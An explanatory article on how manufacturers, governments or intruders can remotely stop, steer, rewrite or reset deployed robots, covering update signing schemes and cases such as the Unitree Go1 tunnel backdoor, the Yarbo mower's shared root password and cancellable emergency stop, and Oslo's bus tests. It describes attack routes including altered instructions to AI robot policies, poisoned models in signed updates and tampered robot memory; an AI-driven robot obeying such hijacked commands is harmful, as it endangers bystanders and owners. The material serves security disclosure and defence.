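# Remote override of deployed robots by their manufacturers

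## What remote override is and which parts of a robot it can reach

Many robots stay connected to their manufacturer after they are sold and can receive commands over that connection. In a demonstration The Verge described in May 2026, security researcher Andreas Makris, in Germany, drove a Yarbo robot lawnmower onto the chest of a reporter nearly 6,000 miles away. Makris said that even after someone pressed the mower's emergency stop, an intruder could turn the machine back on by sending another command, according to Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man*.

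Override means any remote action that replaces what a robot would otherwise do. It takes four forms. Stopping means halting or disabling the robot. Steering means sending it live commands that direct its movements or tasks. Rewriting means making a lasting change to its behaviour by replacing its software, AI model or standing instructions. Resetting means erasing its memories or settings, or returning them to an earlier state. Makris steered the mower, and the command that undid the emergency stop would also have been steering.

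A remote stop, strictly defined, is a command that can only halt or disable a robot. Most connections on today's robots allow much more than that. Override can also affect people other than the robot's buyer. A hospital may own a robot that a contractor operates and that patients and nurses live or work beside, and a command from the manufacturer affects all of them.

### From the motors to the cloud

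A modern robot runs on a stack of computers, with the fastest at the bottom and the most powerful often in another building. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of 89 studies of humanoid robot security, divides the robot into seven layers, from the hardware up to the speech and gestures through which people interact with it. Five places matter for following an override: the motors and their controllers, the onboard computer, the policy, the memory store and the manufacturer's servers.

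Each motor has a fast controller, which repeatedly compares the angle of a joint with a target and sets the motor's effort from the difference. A common rule is

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

where the constant Kp fixes how hard the joint pulls toward its target and Kd damps the movement. A remote party who reaches this layer can alter the constants, the limits on the joints or the firmware, meaning the software built into the hardware. Small changes are enough. Surve and colleagues cite tests on an industrial arm in which tampering with such constants bent its motion without setting off an alarm. They also cite an experiment in which researchers put altered firmware on an industrial robot's control unit, so that its screen misled the operator about what the robot was doing. That firmware survived a restart. A single command to a motor, by contrast, is gone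 a moment later, and altered constants last only if somebody has written them to permanent storage.

Delay limits live remote interference with a robot's low-level control. The humanoid in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) runs this control at 500 cycles a second, or one every 2 milliseconds. The cloud-based part of *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's AI model for robots, takes just under 160 milliseconds to answer a query, or about eighty of those cycles, which is too slow to keep a humanoid balanced. Surve and colleagues report that on one small research humanoid, delays of microseconds inside its own computer made the balance loop miss its deadlines, and the robot fell over. A remote operator therefore sends the robot goals, and its local controllers keep it upright regardless of who set those goals.

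The onboard computer sits above the controllers. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, and found that this computer is an ordinary Linux machine. One master program starts 22 others in a fixed order, beginning with those that set up the network and fetch updates and ending with those that move the body and handle conversation. It also accepts commands to start, stop and restart them. Anyone with root access (full administrative control of a computer) can therefore switch off the program that makes the robot walk, or replace it with another. Stopping the program normally lasts only until the next restart, but a replacement remains in place afterward.

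The policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into actions. Many robots also have a planner above the policy, often a language model, that turns a spoken request into steps. *ECHO* (2026) shows the whole chain on a G1. A server receives a sentence, generates a matching sequence of body movements, and sends it to the robot. There, a small policy reads the state of the joints at every cycle and computes the next angle for each one. A filter smooths out sudden jumps, and the motor controllers move the joints to the resulting angles.

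In this layer, a remote party can change either the policy or the instructions it receives. A new policy file stays on the robot until someone replaces it again, but an instruction may last for only one request. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a small robot arm whose policy runs on another machine. Each request to that machine contains camera images, joint positions and a written instruction, and each reply contains ten movements. Changing the instruction can change the next ten movements without retraining or reloading the policy, though the paper did not establish how cleanly an arm would switch in the middle of a task. If the robot stores the text as a standing instruction, the instruction will remain after a restart.

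Remote override can also reach a robot's memory. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) lists logs, maps, preferences and retrieved documents among the things that such robots use as long-term knowledge. A remote party may delete entries, alter them or plant new ones, and these changes persist after a restart because they are in stored data. Deletion is the hardest to undo because restoring the entries requires a copy kept elsewhere. Memory is also part of a robot's personality, the recognisable manner that its AI model, instructions, settings and stored memories produce together, so an owner can find the robot changed even though nobody has touched its software.

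The last layer is not on the robot. Large models are slow and need special hardware, so Gemini Robotics keeps its main part in the cloud and only a small decoder, which produces the movements, on the robot. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) describes a similar division, in which the cloud model picks the object and a rough destination, and the local controller finds a path that fits the robot's limits and surroundings. Whoever controls the server thus decides where the robot goes, but not its exact movements. Restarting the robot does not undo a change to the cloud model, because the robot reconnects and receives its goals from the altered model.

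### The channels in

Five kinds of connection lead into these layers.

The update channel, often called over-the-air updating, carries new software, firmware or AI models to robots in use. A diagnostic tunnel is a standing connection from the robot to a server, through which support staff can log in. Live commands to move, turn or halt come from a phone app or a control room. Cloud-hosted AI makes some of the robot's decisions on a server and returns the results. A licence check verifies through a server that the owner's account or subscription is still valid, and disables some or all functions if it is not.

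*SoK* (2026), a review of the security and privacy of robots that run on large AI models, adds Bluetooth set-up, live video links and telemetry, the stream of data that a robot sends home, to this list. Telemetry is not override by itself, since it only carries information out, but it does mean that a connection is already open.

| Channel | Stopping | Steering | Rewriting | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
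| Update channel | Yes, with software that disables functions | Only by installing a new route for live commands | Yes, its main purpose | Yes, if the update wipes stored data |
| Diagnostic tunnel with root access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live commands | Yes | Yes, their main purpose | Usually not | Only if the robot accepts a command to wipe itself |
| Cloud-hosted AI | Partly: tasks end when the answers stop | Yes | Yes, by changing the model or its instructions on the server | Yes, for memories on the server |
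| Licence check | Yes, its only power | No | No | No |

Only the licence check comes close to a remote stop in the strict sense, and it is usually there to enforce payment, not safety. Owners see least of the two broadest channels, the diagnostic tunnel and the update channel. A diagnostic tunnel with root access allows all four forms of override at once. The update channel can allow them in two steps, because new software can contain anything, including a new way to receive live commands. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots with AI, places the danger at the point where a file from outside stops being only data and becomes control logic that the robot trusts.

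Live commands need the least skill to abuse, though they look modest by comparison. Surve and colleagues cite a scan of the public internet that found more than 100 systems that ran ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, and would accept basic movement commands from anyone, with no password.

### Why manufacturers keep the connection

The best reason for these connections is that they let manufacturers fix flaws in robots they have already shipped. A robot that nobody can update keeps every flaw it shipped with, including those that researchers and criminals find later. Mayoral-Vilches notes that by 2020 researchers had classified more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robotic systems, and that manufacturers often took years to fix them. The G1 was a current product when he examined it in 2025, yet it ran a version of ROS whose support had ended in May 2023.

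When Yarbo (2026) acknowledged that Makris's core findings were accurate, it sent fixes to its mowers through the update channel and asked customers who had taken their machines offline to reconnect briefly to receive them. There was no other practical way to repair a fleet spread across thousands of gardens. Yarbo later reported that its fixes install automatically once a device is online. Manufacturers can handle a recall the same way. If a software fault makes a gripper close too hard, the manufacturer can correct every unit within days, without asking each owner to ship back a heavy machine.

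Support is probably the most common reason for a manufacturer to keep a remote connection. App control, diagnostics and customer service all depend on it, as Fox News points out in its report on the mower. A technician who can read a robot's logs remotely may save the owner a visit or a week without the machine. Stopping a dangerous robot is the rarest use and the one with the most at stake. The manufacturer may learn from accidents elsewhere that a model is unsafe, while the people standing next to one don't know.

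These reasons justify different amounts of access. Repairs need an update channel but not a permanently open login. Support needs a login only while the owner has a problem and wants help. After the disclosure, Yarbo said it would rebuild its diagnostic access this way, requiring the user's authorisation before each use and logging who connected and why. Yarbo made this promise within a week of the scandal, so it could presumably have built the access this way from the start.

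### Who is at the other end

Four parties may use the same channel. The manufacturer may use it openly, by announcing an update, saying what it does and installing it, or it may act secretly. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 held standing connections to outside servers and sent them data on its state and surroundings without the user's explicit consent. He does not report that anyone used those connections to steer the robot, but one of the two programs that held them open belonged to the update system, so a route for rewriting the robot's software was already in place.

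A government may compel a manufacturer to override its robots, and this possibility now shapes trade policy. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, 2026) discusses a United States ruling that restricts foreign robotics supply chains, and treats networked robots as a plausible vector for surveillance or remote control. "Plausible" is the right word because the claim is based on what the channels would allow and who has legal power over the companies that run them, rather than on recorded cases. These are still sound reasons for caution.

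The fourth party is an intruder who has captured the channel without any right to it. The evidence here is firmer, though most of it comes from researchers who broke in to show that it could be done. Surve and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major public cyberattack had yet targeted humanoids. Makris's demonstration a year later used a mower, and the reporter who lay down for it had agreed to do so.

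The four are hard to tell apart because they can all send the same command. When a robot checks a password or digital credential, it confirms only that the sender holds it. The 2026 *SoK* describes how a tampered software package can steal a robot's credentials, after which forged control messages pass as authentic. A government order would leave even less of a trace, because the manufacturer's own staff would send the command with the manufacturer's keys.

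Intention is therefore a poor test of whether a channel is acceptable. A backdoor is a way into a device that its owner was not told about and cannot switch off, whatever its purpose. The mower's diagnostic tunnel met that definition, even though Yarbo had built it for support and maintenance. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413*, the public notice of the flaw, describes an undocumented login service that users could not disable through any setting and that survived a factory reset.

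The properties that make a channel useful for safety also make it dangerous if misused. A security repair works best if it reaches every unit quickly without waiting for inattentive owners to agree, as would a malicious update. A stop command that bystanders cannot cancel protects people from a hijacked robot, but it also lets a thief or a hostile state freeze a hospital's machines. Stronger passwords help against intruders but not against a manufacturer acting secretly or under orders, because the manufacturer holds the keys.

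Some protections work against all four parties because they do not depend on who sends the command. *From bits to atoms* lists two of them among its defences against compromised firmware: checks that reject any command outside a fixed range, and hardware interlocks, which physically block a dangerous movement whatever the software orders. An emergency stop can rely on software or hardware. If the button only sends a signal to the onboard computer, anyone who controls the software there can cancel the stop, but if it cuts the current to the motors, no remote command can drive them.

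## Software updates: how a manufacturer replaces a robot's code from afar

Cutting power to a robot's motors stops it temporarily. When the power returns, the robot runs whatever software its manufacturer last installed, usually through the update channel. Engineers have worked for years to secure these channels, and the protections are good at blocking outsiders but do very little to restrain the manufacturer.

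### One update from build to restart

To fix a gripper that closes too hard, an engineer corrects the source code. A build server then translates the code into an image, the file of machine instructions that the robot will run.

Next, a signing program reduces the image to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It then combines the hash with the signing key, a secret number the manufacturer uses to mark software as its own, to produce a signature. Every robot carries a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. The manufacturer uploads the image and its signature to a server, along with a version number and the robot model the image is for.

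The robot downloads the image, computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. If the file changed on the way, or if the signer held a different key, the check fails and the robot discards the file. Many devices have two storage slots for their system software. A robot with this design runs from one slot while it writes the new image to the other, so a lost connection or a flat battery leaves the running version intact. The robot then restarts from the new image. If the image fails to start or fails a self-test, the startup program goes back to the old version.

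Small processors often have no room for two copies of their software. Uptane, a standard for vehicle software updates, recommends that such a processor store a backup of its working image elsewhere in the vehicle before overwriting it. It also recommends installing updates only under suitable conditions, such as when the vehicle is parked. Robots need a stricter rule, because a humanoid will fall over if its balance controller restarts while it is standing.

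A check at download protects the robot only at the moment of installation, so secure boot repeats the check at every start. The manufacturer stores a small program and a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. That program verifies the next one before running it, and each later program does the same, up to the operating system. If an intruder has altered the stored software, verification fails and the robot will not start it. Secure boot is meant to catch the kind of altered firmware that survived a restart in the industrial robot experiment that Surve and colleagues cite.

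Old software is a separate problem because its signature normally stays valid. If version 7 has a flaw that lets strangers log in and version 8 fixes it, an attacker who kept a copy of version 7 can still send it to a robot, and it will pass the signature check. The usual defence is a counter that can only go up. The robot uses it to record the highest version number it has accepted, and rejects anything lower. But a robot that has already moved its counter to 8 cannot fall back to version 7 when version 8 crashes, so engineers raise the counter only after the new version has run successfully. If a fault in version 8 turns up a month later, the manufacturer has to reissue the old code as version 9, with the login flaw fixed.

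### Dividing the power to sign

If a manufacturer signs its updates with a single key, anyone who steals that key can put any software on every robot that trusts it. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification, limits this damage by splitting the power to sign among several roles. Work on it began in late 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing and updating software on Linux.

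TUF has four main roles with separate keys. Each role signs a small file of metadata (information about the software), which the device reads before accepting the software.

| Role | What the role signs | Attack it helps to block |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that devices should trust for every role, and how many of them must sign | Continued use of a stolen key, which root can revoke |
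| Targets | The hash and size of each software file | Installing arbitrary software, or sending endless data until the storage is full |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the targets files that belong together | Mixing files from different releases that do not work together |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | Freezing a device by replaying an old answer, so that it never learns of a fix |

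Every metadata file in The Update Framework (TUF) has a version number and an expiry date. The version number lets a device reject metadata older than what it has already seen, and the expiry date lets it detect a server that keeps sending old metadata. An attacker who controls the connection can still block all updates, but the device will detect that it cannot update.

The keys face different risks. A server has to renew the timestamp constantly, so the timestamp key must be on a connected machine, where theft is most likely. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this as a reason for separating the timestamp and snapshot roles, because the snapshot key can then stay offline. A thief with only the timestamp key may hide new updates from a robot for a while but cannot make it install anything. Root keys are rarely used, so a manufacturer can keep them in a safe on hardware that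 never connects to a network. They need this protection because safe recovery is close to impossible if attackers obtain enough of them. In that case, TUF advises assuming that the attackers have already installed malware on the affected machines.

"Enough" is a number that the manufacturer chooses. Each role can have several keys and a threshold, the minimum number that must sign. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any given key in a year. A system with one key then fails with probability 0.02. With three keys and a rule that any two must sign, the thief needs at least two of them:

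3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

The term 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 is the chance that exactly two keys are stolen, counting the three possible pairs, and 0.02³ is the chance that all three are stolen. The rule cuts the yearly risk by a factor of about 17. It also lets the company send updates after losing one key.

This calculation is right only if the thefts are independent, and inside one company they are not. The same administrator may look after all three keys, in the same building and behind the same login system. Suppose half of each key's 2% risk comes from a single event that exposes all three, such as theft by a dishonest administrator, and the other half from separate thefts. The chance of losing at least two keys rises to about 1.03%, nearly nine times the figure for independent thefts and about half the risk of having one key. A government order is the extreme case, because everyone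 who holds a key works for the company that received the order. The risks are closer to independent when different organisations hold the keys, preferably in different countries.

### Uptane's two repositories

Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which, like robots, contain many small computers. Uptane's standard mentions medical devices and drones as possible uses beyond road vehicles. It does not name robots, but the design would apply to them too.

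Carmakers wanted to choose software for each vehicle individually and automatically, which requires a signing key on a connected server. According to *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems made them choose between that convenience and the ability to withstand a break-in. Uptane avoids this choice with two repositories, or software servers. The Image repository holds all the available software, and people sign its contents fairly rarely, using offline keys. The Director repository looks up each vehicle in an inventory and automatically signs a list of the images that vehicle should install. The vehicle's main unit accepts an image only if both repositories give the same length and hashes for it.

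An intruder who takes over the Director can therefore choose only among images that the Image repository already lists. A recommended release counter also rules out old versions, and a recommended hardware identifier rules out images for a different part. The design assumes that an attacker may take over either repository and its keys, but not both repositories.

Uptane is weakest on the smallest controllers. Some are too slow to check more than one signature, so Uptane lets them check only the Director's list, which is called partial verification. Uptane's deployment guide warns that an attacker with the Director's targets key and a way to send traffic on the vehicle's internal network could make such a controller install malicious software. These controllers also have no fully secure way to stop trusting a stolen key. In a robot, the controllers most likely to use partial verification are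 those that run the motors, where bad software does the most physical harm.

### Signed software can still be harmful

A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved a file, but not that the file is harmless. Uptane's standard explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package and compromise of the build system from the threats it addresses. An intruder on the build server can add hostile code before anyone signs the image, and every later check will pass. A valid update can also carry a poisoned AI model, which is harder to inspect than ordinary code.

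The manufacturer normally controls both repositories and all the keys, so neither TUF nor Uptane protects an owner from the manufacturer or from a government that can compel it. Uptane's Director repository makes a targeted attack easier, because it is designed to send different instructions to different vehicles. A manufacturer could send an altered image to the robots in one hospital and no others, and other owners would have no reason to notice.

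In *BYD Shark 6* (2026), the Australian security firm Fortify Labs set out to simulate a carmaker's remote access to a BYD vehicle and show how someone could abuse it. Its researchers removed the vehicle's SIM card, installed their own software by hand on the dashboard computer and connected the car to their own mobile hotspot. They then controlled the software remotely, without administrator rights or firmware changes. They also wired a small computer into the car's internal network to imitate a compromised control unit, and used it to switch off the lights and start the wipers.

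The researchers never accessed BYD's real update channel, so the demonstration is not evidence that BYD has misused it or secures it poorly. The car's internal barriers also worked to some extent and kept the researchers away from the cameras. But a manufacturer that can sign new firmware would start with far more privileges than the researchers had. Fortify Labs points out that this is true of carmakers in every country.

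### Ruter's test of two electric buses

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region of Akershus, tested whether a manufacturer could affect a bus through its data connection and whether the bus's cameras could send pictures out. It tested a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL inside a mountain at Sandvika, where the rock blocked outside signals. Bus-News reports that two outside experts supported the work, Tor Indstøy of the telecoms company Telenor and Arild Tjomsland of the University of South-Eastern Norway. Ruter published its results on 28 October 2025.

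Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus receives updates and diagnostics over a mobile link with a Romanian SIM card. That link reaches the control system for the battery and power supply, and Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or put it out of service. The cameras on both buses tested were not connected to the internet. Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use, which the platform's provider has since fixed. Flaws of that kind might let an intruder use a channel meant for the manufacturer.

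The Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) quotes Ruter as saying that nobody could drive the bus remotely, and includes a statement from the Danish operator Movia that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control. The headline is stronger than the result, because Ruter reported no actual shutdown. Its experts found that the manufacturer had access to the power controls and inferred that it could use this access to stop the bus. They found no sign that anyone had misused the access, as Møller also notes in *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*.

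Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company argues that the bus's communications unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. It added that updates require the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions.

Much of this is compatible with what Ruter found. Ruter had not claimed that Yutong could steer or brake a bus, and a bus that loses battery power stops even if no one can control its accelerator remotely. Ruter and Yutong disagree about whether the manufacturer can use the link to interfere with the battery and power controls. Ruter's finding deserves more weight than the denial on this point because it came from examining a bus. Later reviews have not overturned it. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary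 from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that a British investigation in January 2026 also found remote disabling technically possible, but found no evidence of sabotage. A review by the accountancy firm EY, which Movia released in September 2026, found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. But EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not technically test any buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*.

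The test is much weaker as a comparison of Chinese and European manufacturers. *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, in the German trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, objects that Ruter should have tested a modern European bus with online functions alongside the Yutong. The criticism is fair, because the test compared a Yutong bus that could receive remote updates with a VDL bus that could not.

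Every change to the VDL bus's systems requires a physical connection, so the manufacturer can neither disable nor repair the bus with a remote update.

Britain has accepted that drawback for its Yutong buses. In routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025), the British dealer Pelican says it installs updates only in person, after the operator has given written permission. England has just over 600 of these buses, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), so one urgent repair to all of them would take more than 600 installations. The United States, by contrast, has a waiver for updates to robots that it otherwise restricts.

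Ruter found the Yutong bus easy to isolate because its systems are only loosely integrated and its critical functions can be reached by only one route, which is closed by removing the SIM card. Yutong and Pelican agree that operators can do this without affecting how the bus drives, although Land Transport Guru notes that it also disconnects other systems. Ruter is developing firewalls to keep control local and is introducing a delay on incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they reach the bus.

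Ruter expects this to get harder because the next generation of buses will tie more systems together. A humanoid that gets its plans from a model in the cloud already cannot do its job without a connection, so its owner cannot simply take out the SIM card.

### What owner approval, public logs and reproducible builds add

Ruter's delay is a strong form of owner approval because Ruter controls the equipment that enforces it. Other forms are often much weaker. Uptane's six-step installation procedure does not include a request for the owner's consent, though a manufacturer can add one. If the request is only a message on a screen, the manufacturer's software controls whether the installation waits for an answer, and a later update can remove the message. A firewall or physical switch that the owner controls does not have this weakness.

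Requiring an owner's approval for an update gives the owner time to ask questions, choose a safe time to install it and see whether it has caused trouble elsewhere. Most owners still can't tell what the update contains, because they see only a version number and the manufacturer's notes. Requiring approval also delays repairs. A bus company with engineers may need a few days to review an update, while a household may leave a security fix uninstalled for months.

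The Uptane standard allows more than two repositories, and a vehicle's settings can require matching signatures from several of them before it installs anything. A group of hospitals or a regulator could run a third repository for its robots and sign only the images it had examined. An order to the manufacturer alone would then not be enough to change the software. The third party would have to watch for updates that changed the list of trusted repositories, because they could remove it from the process.

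A public release log is a list of the hashes of all released images. Anyone can read it, and the manufacturer can add entries but not delete them. Robots accept only images that appear in the log. The manufacturer can still release harmful software, but if it sends a special version to one customer, that version's hash stays in the public log permanently. Such a version can be detected only after the fact, and only if someone outside the company watches the log. Uptane recommends that the Image repository be publicly accessible, which would provide some of this transparency, but the standard also lets manufacturers restrict who can read it.

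A hash in a log identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. Reproducible builds let an outside auditor check which source code the file came from. Normally, two builds of the same source code produce slightly different files, because the build tools insert details such as the time and folder names. Engineers can remove these differences, so that anyone with the same source code and tools gets an identical file. The auditor can then rebuild the software and compare its hash with the one in the log. A mismatch would reveal code added on the build server, which a signature check can't detect. The auditor still needs access to the source code, which many manufacturers keep secret, and has to read it well enough to spot a deliberately hidden flaw.

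All of these controls apply to software that arrives as a release. A support engineer with root access through a diagnostic tunnel can edit files on a running robot without creating a new image, a signature or a log entry. The robot then runs the edited files until at least its next restart, when secure boot may catch the change, but only if it checks those files.

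## Remote diagnostic access and shared passwords: how whole fleets became controllable

Support staff often need to log in to a robot behind a customer's home router, which normally blocks connections from outside. A diagnostic tunnel avoids this by having the robot start the connection. Researchers found tunnels that owners had not been told about on Unitree's Go1 robot dog in 2025 and on Yarbo's mowers in 2026. In both cases, a credential that should have given access to at most one robot gave access to robots all over the world.

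### How a tunnel gets past a home firewall

A home router lets many devices share one internet address. When a device in the home contacts a website, the router records the connection and lets the reply in. It drops any message from outside that matches no record. This keeps out most strangers, but also the manufacturer's technicians.

With a diagnostic tunnel, a program on the robot contacts the manufacturer's server soon after the robot goes online. The router allows this because the connection starts inside the home. The program then keeps the connection open, usually by sending a small message at regular intervals. To reach the robot, a technician logs in to the server, which passes commands down the open connection to a login service on the robot. The replies return the same way, and the router treats all of this traffic as part of the connection the robot opened. Tom's Hardware's *Security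 researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* describes hidden software that worked on the same principle, so its maker could reach it even behind a firewall.

Two secrets usually protect a tunnel: the key to the server and the password for the robot's login service. An attacker who gets both can do whatever the login permits, which is everything if it has root access. The number of robots the attacker can reach depends on whether the secrets differ between robots.

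An owner can block a tunnel at the router. AHA! recommends this for the Yarbo mowers, along with watching for unexpected outgoing connections. But few households monitor their outgoing traffic, and an owner who doesn't know about the tunnel has no reason to start.

### The Unitree Go1 and CloudSail

The Go1 sold in the United States for less than $4,000, and both universities and hobbyists bought it. Makris and a second researcher, Kevin Finisterre, were tinkering with their own Go1s when they found a tunnel program that Unitree had not documented. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, the program came pre-installed and started when the robot detected an internet connection. It used CloudSail, a remote-access service from the Chinese company Zhexi Technology. Companies normally use CloudSail to manage their own equipment, but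 Unitree had enrolled its customers' robots.

Access to the service depended on an API key, a long password meant for programs. Anyone with the key could open a tunnel to any Go1 that was online, then use its web controls and watch its cameras without a further login. Unitree shipped the robot's onboard computer with a default password, and an intruder could take full control of any robot whose owner had not changed it.

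CloudSail's records showed that 1,919 devices had connected at some point, though only two were online when the researchers looked. Anyone with the key could therefore have reached each of these robots at one time or another, but not all of them at once. The total still matters more than the number online, because an intruder needs only one brief connection to install software that stays on the robot. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon were among those that could have been vulnerable. A robot dog in a university laboratory is usually on the same network as other research computers, and SecurityWeek notes that an intruder could have used the dog to reach them.

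The public catalogue of security vulnerabilities hosted by MITRE (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-2894 and describes it as an undocumented backdoor that gives complete remote control to the manufacturer and anyone who has the key. Axios called the flaw critical, but the entry rates it medium, at 6.6 out of 10, because the scoring formula assumes that an attacker must first obtain a privileged secret. That assumption fits an intruder but not Unitree, which was the service's customer and did not need to steal anything.

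Unitree told Axios that hackers had "illegally obtained the management key" of the tunnel service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. The company said it had shut the service down, that newer models such as the Go2 and its humanoids had a more secure version, and that many robots on the market have a similar feature. Although the reply presents Unitree as the victim, it confirms the central finding that one key was enough to change the software on customers' robots.

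It is unclear whether Unitree meant to build a surveillance tool. Makris told Axios that he could not tell deliberate design from "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". The Go1 still contained parts of an older, inactive tunnel program, which suggests sloppiness. The researchers also found an unfinished payment page, which suggests that Unitree once planned to sell remote access as a service. But a service planned for Chinese customers would not explain why robots everywhere enrolled automatically, and the researchers wondered whether the payment page was there as an excuse in case someone noticed. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the backdoor intentional, but the two researchers who had taken the robot apart were not willing to say so.

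### Yarbo: one password for 11,000 machines

A year later, Makris found a similar tunnel on a much more dangerous robot, Yarbo's $5,000 machine, which weighs about 200 pounds and can carry mowing blades or a snowblower. Makris examined its phone app in March 2026 and its onboard files in April, and first contacted the company on 12 April. Hollister (2026), in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, reports that Makris found no security contact and that customer support defended remote access as a safe and useful feature. The company also told him that his robot was "completely secure and under your exclusive control".

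Makris published his findings on 7 May without giving Yarbo time to fix the flaws. Researchers normally avoid this because it also informs criminals. Makris argued that Yarbo had built the tunnel deliberately and would take the problem seriously only if the public knew.

Yarbo had installed the tunnel on every robot, and its login gave root access. The root password was the same on all of them. Kaspersky's *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026) adds that the password was stored in one of the robot's software components, where anyone who examined the files could read it. An owner could change the password, but each firmware update reset it to the default.

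The tunnel survived a factory reset because it was part of the robot's original software. AHA! found the tunnel software in the firmware images and reports that the robot restored it during normal start-up. Another program restored deleted files. Yarbo said this program protected critical files from accidental deletion, which is believable, since a mower with missing system files is expensive to repair. But it also soon restored the tunnel if an owner deleted it.

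Attackers could also reach the mowers through MQTT, a common system that lets devices exchange short messages through a central server. Yarbo's app used it to send commands to the robots. *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, credits Markus Lassfolk of the security firm Truesec with reporting the flaws. The app contained a server login that was identical for all users and devices. Anyone with that login could read data from the entire fleet, including serial numbers, and use those numbers to send commands to any robot. Because the login was in the phone app, an attacker didn't have to buy or open a mower to get it. CISA rated this flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

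Makris showed Hollister a map of around 5,400 robots in the United States and Europe and said he was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. Kaspersky gives a figure of 6,000, possibly because it counted a different area or at a different time. Twelve of the robots were within three kilometres of a major power plant. Hollister checked the data by driving to addresses Makris had extracted. He found the robots there, and two owners confirmed that the Wi-Fi passwords were theirs.

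#### The emergency stop

If a remote command can release the mower's emergency stop, as Makris says, the red button only puts the robot's software into a stopped state that other software can end. Under machinery safety standards, a person normally has to release an emergency stop by hand, at the machine.

Accounts differ on how much access the cancelling command needed. Kaspersky links the command to root access, while Hollister describes built-in commands that override the robot's safety features. If Hollister is right, the phone app's login may have been enough, which would make the stop even weaker than Kaspersky suggests. Hollister's demonstration does not settle this, because it tested steering and obstacle avoidance rather than the button. It did show that nothing on the mower intervened when it reached a person lying in its path.

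#### What Yarbo promised and what it has delivered

Yarbo changed its position several times within days. It first told The Verge that its diagnostic system was not publicly accessible. In the company's admission of 8 May, co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann said that it had temporarily disabled the tunnels but would keep remote diagnostics for authorised staff. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) praised the response for its unusual detail but criticised Yarbo for keeping a tunnel that owners could not refuse. By 11 May, Kohlmann had reversed that decision too, pledging that a robot would have no tunnel unless its owner asked for help and chose to install a temporary, one-time connection (Hollister, *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, 2026).

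Yarbo has since published two progress reports. In the first, it said it had retired the old root password and revoked the shared tunnel credentials. In the second, it said that firmware 3.13.11 gives each robot its own credentials for the messaging system, and that the server now limits users to robots they own or have permission to use.

| What the case called for | What Yarbo has reported |
|---|---|
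| An end to the common root password | Done. Neither report states that each robot's new root password is unique, as Kohlmann had promised |
| A separate messaging login for each robot | Done, with firmware 3.13.11 |
| Commands only to a user's own robots | Done, on the server |
| No tunnel unless the owner opts in | Old credentials revoked and server connections disabled. Neither report mentions the opt-in version |
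| A record of who connects and why | Promised in May, absent from both reports |
| An emergency stop that no remote command can cancel | Not promised, and absent from both reports |

The first three rows cover the flaws that let a stranger take over the fleet, so the most urgent work appears to be finished. The last row is the most worrying because better logins only make it harder for an intruder to send the command that releases the stop. Unless Yarbo has also changed the stop itself, the command still works for anyone with a valid login, including Yarbo.

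Kohlmann had said that the first phase of the new diagnostic system would take about a week, and owners noticed that the work was running late. In the discussion under Yarbo's *Hotfix Update*, published about a week after his statement, one customer compared the statement with the new release point by point and complained that nobody had explained the delay. Another reported that a recent update had sent the robot through no-go zones, where it destroyed two garden lights and half a bed of hostas. Yarbo replied that the newest firmware fixed the fault. Because security repairs and new faults can arrive in the same updates, owners who want the repairs have to accept some risk of new faults.

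Outsiders will find it hard to check whether Yarbo has removed the tunnel. Makris could examine the old software because he could get root access to his own robot. Yarbo plans to give each robot a root password and keep it from the owner, which protects well against intruders but leaves only Yarbo with full access. Kohlmann told Hollister that Makris might be able to validate the changes. Kaspersky wrote in July 2026 that it was still unclear whether Yarbo had fixed every flaw.

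### How many robots one leaked secret exposes

If 11,000 robots share one password, an attacker who breaks into one of them can get into all the others without further work. Separate passwords would limit the attacker to that one robot.

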